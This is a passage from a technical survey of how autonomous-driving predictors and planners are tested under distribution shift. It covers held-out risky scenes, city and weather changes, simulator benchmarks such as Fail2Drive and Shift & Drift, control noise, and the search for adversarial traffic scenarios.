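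Together, the three changes cut the collision rate on the held-out scenes by 14% for MTR (from 0.100 to 0.086) and by 6% for A-VRNN. The new training term was essential, since the other two changes alone raised MTR's rate by 3%.

The remedy also made MTR less accurate. Its average displacement error on the held-out scenes rose by 20%, from 0.74 to 0.89 metres, while A-VRNN's fell from 2.13 to 1.91. Stoler and colleagues explain that MTR already had a training term that favours the forecast closest to the recorded path, and this now competes with the term that favours avoiding collisions. MTR's collision rate on ordinary scenes also fell by 16%, from 0.044 to 0.037. The ratio of its collision rates on risky and ordinary scenes therefore stayed about the same, which means the remedy reduced collisions in both but gave no particular help with unfamiliar danger.

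### Three tests from one dataset

Navarro and colleagues applied their general form to about 45,000 Waymo scenarios, using 70% for training, 15% for tuning and 15% for testing. They tested four predictors of different sizes (AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a reduced version of MTR) and a small "naive" predictor, which receives the ego vehicle's past movement but no map or data about other road users. They built three test sets.

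BackgroundAgents tests whether a predictor can ignore bystanders. It uses labels from *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), in which five people reviewed each scene and marked every road user whose presence could influence the driver. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it, and on average only 13% of road users were relevant. Navarro and colleagues count the remaining road users in each scenario, hold out the 15% of scenarios with the most, and delete these bystanders before the test. Since the bystanders are supposed to be irrelevant, deleting them should not change a good forecast for the ego vehicle.

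EgoSafeShift holds out the 15% of scenarios with the highest danger scores, which Navarro and colleagues calculate from the ego vehicle's perspective with their scoring toolkit.

Environments holds out unusual road networks. It turns each map into a graph, a set of points and connections, and summarises the graph's shape by calculating how heat would spread through it. An algorithm then sorts the results into ten clusters, and the test set consists of the clusters that are most uniform and most distinct from the others. These clusters contain the simpler roads, mostly long parallel lanes with few junctions, while the training data keep the dense city layouts. The test therefore shows whether a predictor trained on complicated roads also works on simpler ones, which is the reverse of what many people would expect from a robustness test.

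The BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift test sets share only 1% of their combined scenarios, whereas two random selections of that size would share about 8%. Scenes with many bystanders therefore rarely rank among the most dangerous. SafeShift's original score divides by the number of road users, which would lower the ranking of crowded scenes if EgoSafeShift does the same.

Each cell in the next table gives the change in final displacement error (minFDE) from seen to held-out scenarios, followed by the change in collision rate.

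| | BackgroundAgents | EgoSafeShift | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +12% / −12% | +3% / +8% | −5% / −7% |
| AutoBot | +27% / +12% | +21% / +45% | +37% / −2% |
| SceneTransformer | +23% / −34% | +8% / +21% | +17% / −9% |
| Wayformer | +21% / −37% | +11% / +27% | +8% / 0% |
| MTR | +21% / −39% | +11% / +28% | +8% / −8% |
| Average | +21% / −22% | +11% / +26% | +13% / −5% |

EgoSafeShift has the smallest average increase in displacement error and is the only test on which every predictor's collision rate rose. It would therefore rank as the easiest of the three tests on displacement error but the hardest on collisions. Navarro and colleagues also combine such results into a single robustness score, but the separate figures show more clearly what went wrong.

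The two measures can move in opposite directions because displacement error compares a forecast with the target's own recorded path, while the collision rate compares it with other road users' paths. If a car is travelling along a clear, straight road at 25 m/s and a predictor forecasts 23 m/s, the forecast is 16 metres short after eight seconds. That is a large error, but there is nothing to hit. At a crowded junction, a forecast that is half a metre off could collide with a cyclist. Navarro and colleagues give a similar reason for the Environments results. The straight roads in Environments require less manoeuvring around others, but a predictor still has to predict braking and acceleration correctly.

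### Does deleting bystanders reduce collisions?

The fall in collisions on BackgroundAgents is harder to interpret, because the test removes road users that a forecast might otherwise have hit. Roelofs and colleagues partly checked this by running the same predictors on the same scenes before and after deleting the bystanders. The collision rate hardly changed, going from 0.187 to 0.194 for Wayformer and from 0.211 to 0.210 for one version of SceneTransformer. It rose slightly for the other four models they tested. So deleting bystanders doesn't reduce collisions in a typical scene.

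The naive predictor's collision rate also fell by 12%, even though it never receives the positions of other road users and so deleting them can't change its forecasts. There are two likely explanations. Scenes with many bystanders may happen to leave the ego vehicle more room, or the collision count may include bystanders in the ordinary scenes but not in the altered ones. Running the predictors on the held-out scenes with the bystanders still in place would help show which is right. Without that comparison, the lower collision rate is not evidence that the predictors became safer.

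In Roelofs and colleagues' experiment, deleting bystanders raised or lowered the average displacement error for a single scene by 25 to 38% of its usual size. The mean error over all scenes rose by only 2 to 8% because many forecasts improved, including 43% of those from one predictor, MultiPath++.

After the deletion, a few forecasts had the car turning right in the middle of a straight road. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the predictors had been inferring the road's position from parked cars, even though they also had a map. Another possible cause is that nearly empty scenes are rare in the training data. Training MultiPath++ on the full dataset instead of a tenth of it reduced its sensitivity from 37% to 25%.

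These results depend on people's judgement of which road users affected the driver. A mark from one of the five labellers was enough to count a road user as relevant, and a quarter of those counted had only one. Roelofs and colleagues chose this cautious rule because deleting someone who did affect the driver would make the recorded path the wrong answer.

### Unfamiliar roads and unfamiliar combinations

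Ye and colleagues built their test from Argoverse, the predecessor of Argoverse 2. They described each of 245,414 recordings by 21 features, such as how sharply the lane bends, and compressed these into two numbers. They then used an algorithm to group the recordings into ten clusters and held out three, which contained 27% of the data. Average displacement error on the held-out clusters was 7% higher for LaneGCN, a predictor that relies heavily on the lane network, 12% higher for the more recent HiVT, and more than three times as high for a simple nearest-neighbour method.

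Their remedy gives the predictor each vehicle's distance along the centre line of its lane and its sideways distance from that line, instead of its position on a flat grid. A car following a bend then looks much like one on a straight road. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar clusters shrank to about 1.6% for the three strongest predictors, and accuracy on familiar roads fell only slightly.

Stoler and colleagues tried a version of this remedy on SafeShift's danger split, giving the models both kinds of coordinates. It reduced MTR's collisions by 1% and increased A-VRNN's by 4%. They suspect that the lane information did more harm than good for pedestrians and cyclists, who often aren't in lanes. They also point out that a car can follow its lane and still hit someone at a junction. A method that works well for unfamiliar road shapes can be nearly useless for near misses, which is a good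 reason to test it on more than one kind of shift.

In *LongComp*, Stoler, Francis and Oh (2025) object that both kinds of split mix many properties together. A scenario may have a high danger score because the car is speeding, because others are close, or both, and a drop in accuracy won't show which of these made prediction harder. They therefore give two labels to every road user whose path the software must forecast. One describes the road user's own situation, including its speed, lane and any signs or crosswalks ahead, and the other describes the road users around it. Clustering produces 11 types of each label. The labels use only the history, so they don't reveal the future path.

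These labels allow two tests. In the closed-world test, both labels occur in the training data but never together. For example, the predictor may have trained on cars turning left and on cars with a cyclist alongside, but never on a car turning left with a cyclist alongside. In the open-world test, at least one label is absent from the training data. MTR's error rose by 5.0% in the closed-world test and 14.7% in the open-world test, averaged over three displacement measures.

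Unlike SafeShift's comparison, this one separates difficulty from unfamiliarity. LongComp measures difficulty by the error of a Kalman filter, a simple formula that continues each road user's recent movement. By that measure, both test sets were about 20% harder than the tuning data, but prediction error rose almost three times as much on the open-world set as on the other. This is good evidence that unfamiliarity itself makes predictions worse. One weakness is that LongComp assigns individual road users, rather than whole scenes, to training or test, so a predictor may be tested on one car after training on another from the same scene.

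LongComp also tests a remedy that adds a set of small network modules the predictor can combine in new ways and trains the predictor to estimate how difficult each case is. Stoler and colleagues report that this reduced the two gaps to 2.8% and 11.5%. However, these figures compare the improved predictor's errors on unfamiliar cases with the original predictor's errors on familiar ones, and the improved predictor also did better on familiar cases. When the improved predictor's own errors on familiar cases are the baseline, the open-world gap narrowed only to about 13%, and the closed-world gap widened to about 7% because accuracy improved more on familiar cases than on unfamiliar ones. Its forecasts still became more accurate on average in both tests.

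### Unfamiliar places and weather

Place and weather are easy to split by because recordings usually come with a location and date. In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) released 600,000 ten-second scenes that the Russian company Yandex had recorded in six places over three seasons. They trained their predictors on scenes from Moscow in dry weather. The shifted test came from Tel Aviv and from Ann Arbor in the United States, and included rain and snow. The average displacement error of a single predictor rose by 31%, from 0.83 to 1.08 metres. Averaging five copies of a stronger predictor gave better results, but the error still rose by 26%. Since the place and the weather changed together, these figures can't show how much each contributed.

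Malinin and colleagues argue that no predictor will work in every unfamiliar situation, so predictors should at least signal when their output is uncertain. The vehicle could then slow down or ask a remote operator for help. The uncertainty estimates from their predictors barely separated shifted scenes from familiar ones, scoring between 51 and 53% on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation scores 100%. Researchers still use the dataset to work on this problem. In *Forecasting the Past*, for example, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026) use it to test a new method of detecting shift.

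Similar tests exist for planners that work from camera images. The nuScenes dataset comes from Boston and Singapore, and its standard split puts both cities in training and test, so it can't show how well a system transfers from one to the other. *CityGen* (2026) introduces a split that trains on all the Singapore scenes and tests on all the Boston ones. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tests the opposite direction with SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner. After training only on Boston, SparseDrive had an average displacement error of 0.61 metres there and 1.06 to 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. Its collision rate also rose, from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%.

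In *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three planners built on vision-language models, which process images and text together. These models learn from huge collections of general material before being trained to drive, but this didn't make the planners immune to a change of city. After training in Boston, their average error was 2.6 to 2.9 metres higher in Singapore than in Boston. After training in Pittsburgh, it was 2.3 to 3.3 metres higher in Miami than in Pittsburgh, although that experiment had only 858 training examples.

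Cui and colleagues then adapted the planners with images from the new city but no recorded paths from it. This reduced the error in Singapore by 0.26 to 0.39 metres. For two of the three planners, the gap between the cities still grew because the error in Boston fell more. Their main results cover only displacement in everyday driving, and they say robustness in rare situations remains unproven.

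Singapore is a severe test for any system trained in Boston because its traffic drives on the left. Training on several other cities may still help. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports that additional training on the three American cities in nuPlan, with no data from Singapore, reduced a planner's sideways error in Singapore from 8.64 to 5.60 metres. The remaining error is still more than the width of a lane.

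### The limits of recorded data

The main objection to all these tests is that a held-out tail contains only recorded events. If a dataset has no footage of a child running out from behind a parked van, no split will contain any. Even the riskiest fifth of a mostly uneventful dataset consists largely of people handling traffic successfully.

The counterfactual probe doesn't solve this problem. It can identify a scene where a driver prevented an accident by braking early, but the test then uses the original recording, in which the driver brakes. The predictor never has to forecast what a distracted driver would have done, even though that was the reason for selecting the scene.

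Holding out risky scenes also produces a predictor that nobody would want to use, since a company has good reason to train its software on the most dangerous recordings it owns. The test therefore measures how well a type of predictor learns from mild scenes more than how a finished product would behave.

Stoler and colleagues reply that road tests can endanger people and that generated scenes still fall short of real ones, so they use the held-out scenes as a substitute for rarer and worse events. This is reasonable when a predictor fails, because software that has trouble with real near misses is unlikely to do better in an emergency. A pass is much weaker evidence, since nearly everyone in the recordings got through safely.

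## Driving in simulation through unfamiliar situations

A researcher can use a simulator to test situations that nobody has recorded, for example by putting a crocodile or a wall in the road and letting the software drive towards it.

A simulated test can still resemble the training data. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that the usual CARLA benchmarks reuse objects and scenario types from training, so a high score may reflect memorisation. The usual nuPlan test set, Val14, comes from the same cities as the training data. Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, ran five very different planners on it, and all of them scored between 84 and 94 out of 100. Both groups conclude that researchers should test generalisation by letting a system drive in situations it hasn't trained on.

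### Early tests

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) introduces CARNOVEL, a set of unfamiliar simulated scenes, because no existing benchmark tested whether driving software could recognise such a scene and cope with it. The benchmark measures detection by how closely the software's uncertainty tracks its infractions, recovery by the share of manoeuvres it completes, and adaptation by how efficiently it learns from an expert's feedback during the drive.

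Filos and colleagues' planner uses several copies of a network, each of which rates how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. The copies tend to agree in familiar scenes, so disagreement suggests that a scene is unfamiliar. In its most cautious version, the planner chooses the path whose lowest rating is highest. Suppose three copies rate a swerve at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and rate braking at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Either of the first two copies alone would swerve, but the combined planner brakes because the lowest rating is 0.4 for braking and 0.01 for the swerve. This method beat the alternatives they tried on CARNOVEL.

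interPlan adds rare situations to nuPlan's simulator, including jaywalking pedestrians, accident sites and construction zones. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, found that the leading planners of the time had critical weaknesses in them. They designed the scenarios by hand or with simple rules, which kept the number small. Canevaro and colleagues count 80 and consider that too few for thorough validation. With 80 independent scenarios, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so only large differences between planners would stand out. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) uses interPlan's configuration tools to build a further set, with eight types of interaction in ten base scenarios each, which again makes 80.

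### How the simulators score a drive

CARLA's main measure is the Driving Score, which *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. If a collision multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that finishes its route with one collision scores 60. The stricter Success Rate is the share of routes that the software finishes in time with no infraction, so the same drive counts as a failure.

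nuPlan's closed-loop score combines hard conditions with a weighted average. *Driving is a Game* (2025) gives it as a product of the two parts, which with nuPlan's usual weights is

score = (product of the conditions) × (5*T* + 5*P* + 4*S* + 2*C*) / 16.

*T* is 1 if the time to collision stays above 0.95 seconds and 0 otherwise. *P* is the planner's progress as a share of the human driver's, *S* falls below 1 if the planner speeds, and *C* is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within comfortable limits. Each condition is normally 1 but becomes 0 if the planner causes a collision with another road user, leaves the drivable area or makes less than 20% of the human's progress. Lesser violations, such as hitting a traffic cone, make it 0.5.

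Suppose a planner drives safely and legally but brakes too sharply for comfort and covers 60% of the human's distance. Its score is (5 + 3 + 4 + 0) / 16 = 0.75. If it also hits a cone, the score falls to 0.375. If the planner covers only 19% of the distance, it scores 0, the same as if it had hit a person. Karnchanachari and colleagues tuned this formula by hand and called it an initial proposal. Papers usually report the score multiplied by 100.

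### Changing one thing at a time

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, consists of 100 pairs of short routes in a large CARLA town. The first route in each pair has a standard CARLA situation or ordinary driving. The second has the same road, starting points and traffic with one change, such as a zebra in place of a crossing pedestrian. A difference in score should therefore come from the change, apart from random variation between runs, which the team reduced by averaging three runs. The changes belong to 17 classes of scenario, and developers may not train on any of them.

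Across the seven learned models tested, the Success Rate fell by 22.8% on average, and the harmonic mean of Driving Score and Success Rate fell by 16.3%, both in relative terms. (The harmonic mean of *a* and *b* is 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average.) The Success Rate of SimLingo, which drives from a single front camera using a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a loss of 24.3 percentage points or 30.6%. The average Driving Score fell by only 8.6%, since a model that has a collision can still finish the route and keep part of the score.

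The average does not show the large differences between the four categories of change. The next table covers the four models that drove well on the familiar routes.

| What is new | Example | Average drop in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Something irrelevant | Roadworks in the opposite lane | 4% |
| The look of something to slow or stop for | An animal crosses instead of a pedestrian | 7% |
| The look of something to steer around | Roadworks without the usual cones | 34% |
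| The behaviour required | Trucks block the whole road | 54% |

Poor vision can't fully explain the lower scores, because one of the four models, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet its harmonic mean fell by 25.0%, more than any sensor-based model's. It scored 100 at standard roadworks and 0 when the cones were missing but the large warning sign was still there. TransFuser++, which combines a camera with a laser scanner, had the opposite weakness. It scored only 33 at standard roadworks and 0 when the main warning sign was missing. On one blocked road, it correctly detected a vehicle ahead but still planned to continue at full speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations with particular CARLA objects and had no general concept of free and occupied space.

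Irrelevant objects could trigger the same associations. PlanT 2.0 made a large evasive manoeuvre around a single mailbox on the centre line, apparently because the mailbox's position resembled that of a cone at roadworks.

The most extreme test puts a wall across the road. In four of its five versions, the wall carries a full-size photograph of a road. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds, until the simulator removes the wall. All four models scored around 100 on the same stretch without the wall and 0 with it. SimLingo planned a path along the photographed road and identified a car in the photograph. TransFuser++ also drove into the wall, although it has a laser scanner, which measures distance and can't be fooled by a photograph in the same way.

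The paired design works best when both routes require the same response. Replacing a pedestrian with a zebra changes only the appearance of something the car must stop for anyway. But for the wall, the blocked road and pedestrians walking in the lane, the familiar route has nothing in the way. Those pairs compare an easy drive with a hard one, so the drop reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity, as it does in SafeShift's danger split. The 54% drop is good evidence that the models can't handle these situations, but weaker evidence that unfamiliarity hurts more when it affects behaviour than when it affects appearance.

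Gerstenecker and colleagues checked that the shifted routes are possible to drive. They extended an existing rule-based program, which also receives exact information from the simulator, with rules for the new scenarios. Its harmonic mean was 96.3 on the familiar routes and 94.6 on the shifted ones. The learned models' failures therefore can't be due to routes that are impossible to drive even with exact information. The result doesn't show whether rules generalise better than learning, because the developers wrote these rules after designing the situations.

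Percentage changes should also be read carefully when a model drives badly to begin with. On the routes with unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, a model called UniAD improved by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13 points.

### Later results on Fail2Drive

Researchers have since tested other models and systems on Fail2Drive, and several do much better than the original seven. Some of these models are older than the benchmark. Most of the figures in the next table come from *AutoAgent0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), and the second row comes from *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026).

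| System | Success Rate, familiar routes | Success Rate, shifted routes |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| SimLingo with RoG-DAgger | 80.0% | 66.0% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% |

BridgeDrive succeeded on more of the shifted routes than any of the seven learned models tested in April. Its Success Rate was still 21% lower on shifted routes than on familiar ones, close to the earlier average drop of 22.8%. Better driving raised the scores on both kinds of route but did not narrow the gap much. A later section discusses whether to judge robustness by the score on shifted routes or by the drop.

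Zhong and colleagues narrowed the gap between familiar and shifted routes by training SimLingo on corrections of its own mistakes. They let it drive on CARLA's training routes and had an expert program take over before or after an error. Success on shifted routes rose by 11 percentage points and hardly changed on familiar ones. The training routes contained no fully blocked roads, but the new version slowed down and stopped for them, whereas the original often kept its speed and crashed. Zhong and colleagues also replaced the language model inside SimLingo, which may have contributed to the improvement, although preliminary tests found little difference between the two models.

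AutoAgent0 leaves the driving model as it is and adds a supervisor. A rule-based program checks each planned path for collisions and other problems. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses another manoeuvre, such as reversing or going around an obstacle, and revises it until it passes.

When Liu and colleagues added only the checker to SparseDriveV2, a weaker model than BridgeDrive, collisions fell from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the Success Rate also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. A car that stops for an obstacle still has to get past it. Braking according to the safe distances of RSS had a similar effect, reducing SparseDriveV2's success on shifted routes from 52.5% to 45.0%. The complete system raised success on the same routes to 85.0%. But each recovery decision takes seconds, and a real car approaching an obstacle may not have that long.

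In *ROSE-Drive*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) achieve the highest scores so far by surrounding a driving model with programmed skills for tasks such as merging and passing obstacles. Before they adapted the system to Fail2Drive, it raised SimLingo's average success over both kinds of route from 67.2% to 80.0%. They then had coding agents study the system's drives on some of the benchmark's routes and revise its skills and rules, and the average rose to 92.0%. The 80.0% is the better measure of generalisation because, although no network weights changed, the system was no longer unfamiliar with the situations used to improve it. Fail2Drive's rules also reserve the benchmark strictly for testing.

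### Driving in new cities

Fail2Drive's situations are artificial. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro et al., July 2026) uses real traffic filmed by drones in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. Canevaro and colleagues converted the recordings into 1,182 nuPlan scenarios, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than the usual test set. They then tested, without further training, planners that had been trained on nuPlan's own data from the United States and Singapore.

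Closed-loop tests built on recordings from a car leave out road users the car couldn't see. If a van hid a cyclist from the recording car, the simulator has no cyclist there, so a planner that takes a different path and drives behind the van finds the space empty. Drone footage solves this problem because it includes everyone in the drone's view, whichever path the planner takes.

A drone recording has no ego vehicle, so Canevaro and colleagues chose ego vehicles from the cars that moved faster than 1 m/s and whose tracked outlines never overlapped another road user's. They replayed each car's real path in the simulator, discarded scenarios in which that path failed, and inspected the rest by eye. The 1,182 scenarios aren't all independent, because the 18-second windows overlap by 6 seconds and several cars in one window can each serve as the ego vehicle. The effective sample is therefore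 smaller, though probably still much larger than interPlan's.

The next table gives results with other road users replaying their recorded movements. The last two columns are for the new cities.

| Planner | Val14 score | New-city score | Made at least 20% of the human's progress | Caused no collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.84 | 48.07 | 66.7% | 89.3% |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.27 | 34.00 | 52.4% | 86.0% |
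| PLUTO (imitation plus rules) | 92.88 | 36.74 | 52.7% | 89.0% |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.87 | 37.49 | 63.3% | 78.9% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 93.87 | 72.57 | 91.4% | 89.3% |
| Human driver's recorded path | 96.39 | 90.71 | 99.8% | 100% |

Imitation planners learn to copy human driving, whereas CaRL, the planner of Jaeger and colleagues, learned by trial and error in simulation. It was almost level with PDM-Closed and PLUTO on Val14 but 24.5 points ahead of the next best planner in the new cities. The human score there, 90.71, is high partly because Canevaro and colleagues loosened several safety thresholds.

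The last two columns show that CaRL outscored PDM-Closed mostly by making more progress. Both caused collisions in 10.7% of scenarios, but in a third of the scenarios PDM-Closed made less than 20% of the human's progress, which gives a score of zero. CaRL's collision rate is still respectable, because it drove much further through the same crowds and so had more chances to hit someone. When the other vehicles reacted to the planner, CaRL was less safe than PDM-Closed, causing collisions in 15.6% of scenarios against 9.9%, although its overall score was still 20 points higher.

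The size of CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed also depends heavily on one city. Sindelfingen supplied 490 of the 1,182 scenarios, and there CaRL scored 73.5 and PDM-Closed 27.2. In the other four cities together, the averages work out at 71.9 and 62.8, and in Munich the two planners were nearly level, at 57.6 and 57.0. CaRL had the best overall average with or without Sindelfingen.

PDM-Closed scored 77.8 in San Francisco, much closer to its Val14 result than any of its scores in German cities. The American traffic may have been more familiar, or the scenarios may have been easier. Canevaro and colleagues leave it to future work to separate the effects of road layout, crowding and driving customs.

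### Noise in the controls

Canevaro and colleagues' second test keeps the same scenarios, but at every time step it adds an error to the acceleration and steering rate that the planner requests. These errors push the car into states that the planner did not choose, so the planner has to correct the car's course.

Uncorrelated noise is a fresh random error at each step:

applied command = planner's command + *σε*ₖ,

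where *ε*ₖ is a new draw from the standard normal distribution and *σ* sets the size of the errors. An error to the left at one step makes an error to the left at the next step no more likely, so the errors partly cancel out. The effect is like a jittery steering motor.

Correlated noise behaves more like a crosswind or a misaligned wheel, which pushes the same way for a while. Canevaro and colleagues model it with an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the error *x* at one step depends on the error at the step before:

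*x*ₖ₊₁ = *x*ₖ + *θ*(*μ* − *x*ₖ)Δ*t* + *σ*√Δ*t* *ε*ₖ.

The middle term pulls the error back towards its long-run average *μ*, which is zero here, at a rate *θ* of 2 per second. The last term adds new randomness. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, the formula becomes

*x*ₖ₊₁ = 0.8*x*ₖ + 0.32*σε*ₖ,

so 80% of each error carries over to the next step. An error of 1 m/s² in acceleration shrinks to 0.8 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.33 after half a second, apart from any new randomness.

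At the highest level, *σ* is 0.3 radians per second for the steering rate and 1.5 m/s² for acceleration. The table gives the Val14 scores at that level, averaged over three runs, with other road users replaying their recorded movements.

| Planner | No noise | Uncorrelated | Correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
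| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 |

In one example with correlated noise, Diffusion Planner drifted from the centre of its lane over several seconds and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed near the centre.

Correlated noise harmed every planner more than uncorrelated noise did, but the comparison between the two isn't quite fair. Canevaro and colleagues used the same values of *σ* for both so that readers could compare them directly, yet *σ* has a different effect in each formula. With steps of 0.1 seconds, a typical single error is about half as large with correlated noise, but uncorrected errors add up to a larger total. After five seconds at the highest noise level without correction, the steering angle would typically be off by about 18 degrees with correlated noise and 12 degrees with uncorrelated noise. Some of the extra harm may therefore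 come from the larger total disturbance rather than from any special difficulty with persistent errors. The comparison between planners is still fair in this respect because they all faced the same noise.

Canevaro and colleagues also combined the two tests by adding noise in the new cities. The noise lowered scores less there than on Val14, although the researchers say it compounds the difficulty of unfamiliar streets. The strongest correlated noise lowered Diffusion Planner's score by 37 points on Val14 and by only 7.5 in the new cities. Every planner also lost a smaller share of its original score in the new cities, probably because many scenarios there already scored zero and couldn't score any lower.

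### Why CaRL did better

Canevaro and colleagues suggest three reasons for CaRL's results. Its training rewarded roughly what nuPlan measures. During training, CaRL also tried random variations of its own actions, so it often had to recover from bad positions, and it drove both in traffic that replays recordings and in traffic that reacts.

Jaeger and colleagues designed CaRL's reward so that the behaviour that maximises it would also maximise the benchmark's metric. Of the reasons for CaRL's higher score, this one matters most for interpreting the benchmark, because it could mean that CaRL is better at scoring points than at driving. At each step the reward is the share of the route CaRL has just covered, multiplied by penalties for lesser faults such as speeding. A collision ends the episode, so the planner can earn nothing more. Imitation planners are not trained on such a reward, so they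 cannot learn from it that standing still earns a zero. PlanTF and PLUTO lost most of their points by standing still.

But the match between reward and metric probably doesn't explain everything. PDM-Closed is also designed around goals much like the ones nuPlan measures, and its score still fell by almost half. Human drivers made the required progress in 99.8% of the scenarios, so a planner that doesn't move in them has a real fault, although a stationary car is usually less dangerous than one driven recklessly. The match also doesn't readily explain the noise results, because all the planners did well on the same metric before the noise began.

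Random exploration explains those better, but it also makes the noise test less unfamiliar for CaRL, which learned to drive while its own actions varied at random. The imitation planners had also had some practice at recovering from disturbed positions, but it helped them much less. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of reward, training method and flexibility. They also tested only one reinforcement learning planner, so the results are stronger evidence for CaRL than for the method in general. It would be useful to train an imitation planner further with CaRL's reward, and to score all five planners on a measure that none of their developers had aimed for.

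### The limits of simulated traffic

A planner's closed-loop score depends on how the simulator moves the other traffic. PLUTO scored 36.7 in the new cities when other road users replayed their recorded movements and 63.0 when the other vehicles reacted to it. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that the reacting vehicles leave larger gaps than real drivers did. Reacting vehicles can also create collisions that never happened on the road. When the simulator replayed the human driver's path among them, it counted the driver as causing a collision in 22% of scenarios, because the other cars were no longer where the driver had seen them. *nuPlan-R* (2025) tries to make nuPlan's traffic more realistic with simulated road users that react to one another. It also reports the share of scenarios in which a planner avoids a score of zero, which helps distinguish outright failure from mediocre driving.

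The planners in *Shift & Drift* receive the exact positions of other road users, so the test leaves out errors in perception. Fail2Drive includes cameras and laser scanners, but CARLA's images are only partly realistic. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. The claim that it is necessary is plausible for models trained in CARLA, like most of those they tested, but a system trained only on real images might fail in CARLA just because the images look wrong.

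Newer simulators reconstruct scenes from real camera recordings and let a model drive through them for 20 to 100 seconds. *LaWanle* uses three of these simulators to test 269 turns and reports that the same model can complete a turn from one starting point and fail it from another. A single run per scenario can therefore give a misleading result even when the images are realistic.

Designed tests also include only situations their designers thought of, such as the animals, walls and roadworks in Fail2Drive. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that no amount of testing can cover the whole long tail of rare situations.

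## Generating dangerous scenarios by search and learning

A computer can search for dangerous situations that no designer thought of. It usually starts from a scene in which nothing goes wrong, changes how one or more other road users move, and lets the planner drive. It repeats this until the ego vehicle crashes or nearly crashes.

Researchers generate dangerous scenarios because driving recordings contain so few of them, and holding out the riskiest recordings for testing can't produce a crash that nobody recorded. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* that the shortage gets worse as driving software improves, because its failures become rarer.

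A search can also target the weak points of one particular planner, whereas a handcrafted test gives every planner the same situations. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) tested two learned driving systems in CARLA. Each collided on about 17% of handcrafted intersection routes, but when a search adapted the traffic to each system, both collided in about 80% of scenes. Although the two tests used different routes, the difference in collision rates is large.

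### A cut-in as an optimisation problem

Let *θ* stand for the numbers that the program may change, such as another car's steering and acceleration at each time step, and let *f*(*θ*) be the path the ego vehicle takes in response. Most methods look for the *θ* that minimises

*D*(*θ*, *f*(*θ*)) + *λP*(*θ*).

*D* measures the distance between the ego vehicle and the other car, so a low value means danger. *P* is a penalty for implausible movement, such as leaving the road, and *λ* sets its weight. Many methods also impose hard limits or reject unsuitable results afterwards.

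Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s when a car from the next lane moves in front of it at 10 m/s. The program chooses only the gap between them at that moment. If the ego vehicle takes one second to respond, the gap shrinks by 5 metres before it brakes. Braking at a rate *a* then takes up another 5² / (2*a*) metres. To avoid a collision without swerving, a planner that brakes at 5 m/s² therefore needs a gap of 7.5 metres. A planner that brakes at 8 m/s², about the limit for most cars, needs 6.6 metres.

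| Gap at the cut-in | Planner that brakes at 5 m/s² | Hardest possible braking, 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2.5 m to spare | 3.4 m to spare |
| 7 m | Collision | 0.4 m to spare |
| 5 m | Collision | Collision |

Only gaps between about 6.6 and 7.5 metres reveal a fault in this planner, because it avoids a crash at larger gaps and braking can't prevent one at smaller gaps. A search that only minimises distance does not favour a 7-metre gap over a 5-metre one. The result depends on the assumed reaction time. If it is 0.6 seconds instead of one second, hard braking needs only 4.6 metres, so a crash in the 5-metre cut-in becomes avoidable.

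### Early methods: KING, STRIVE and CaDRE

KING controls the steering and acceleration of each nearby car at 80 time steps, or 640 numbers for four cars. The objective it minimizes is made up of the average distance between the ego vehicle and the closest other car, a penalty if the other cars get too close to one another, and a penalty if they leave the road.

Hanselmann and colleagues minimise this cost using a bicycle model, which calculates a car's path from its steering and acceleration as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. They then use calculus to find the gradient, which shows how a small change in each action would affect the later distances. The program adjusts all 640 numbers to lower the cost, runs the simulation again with the planner reacting, and repeats.

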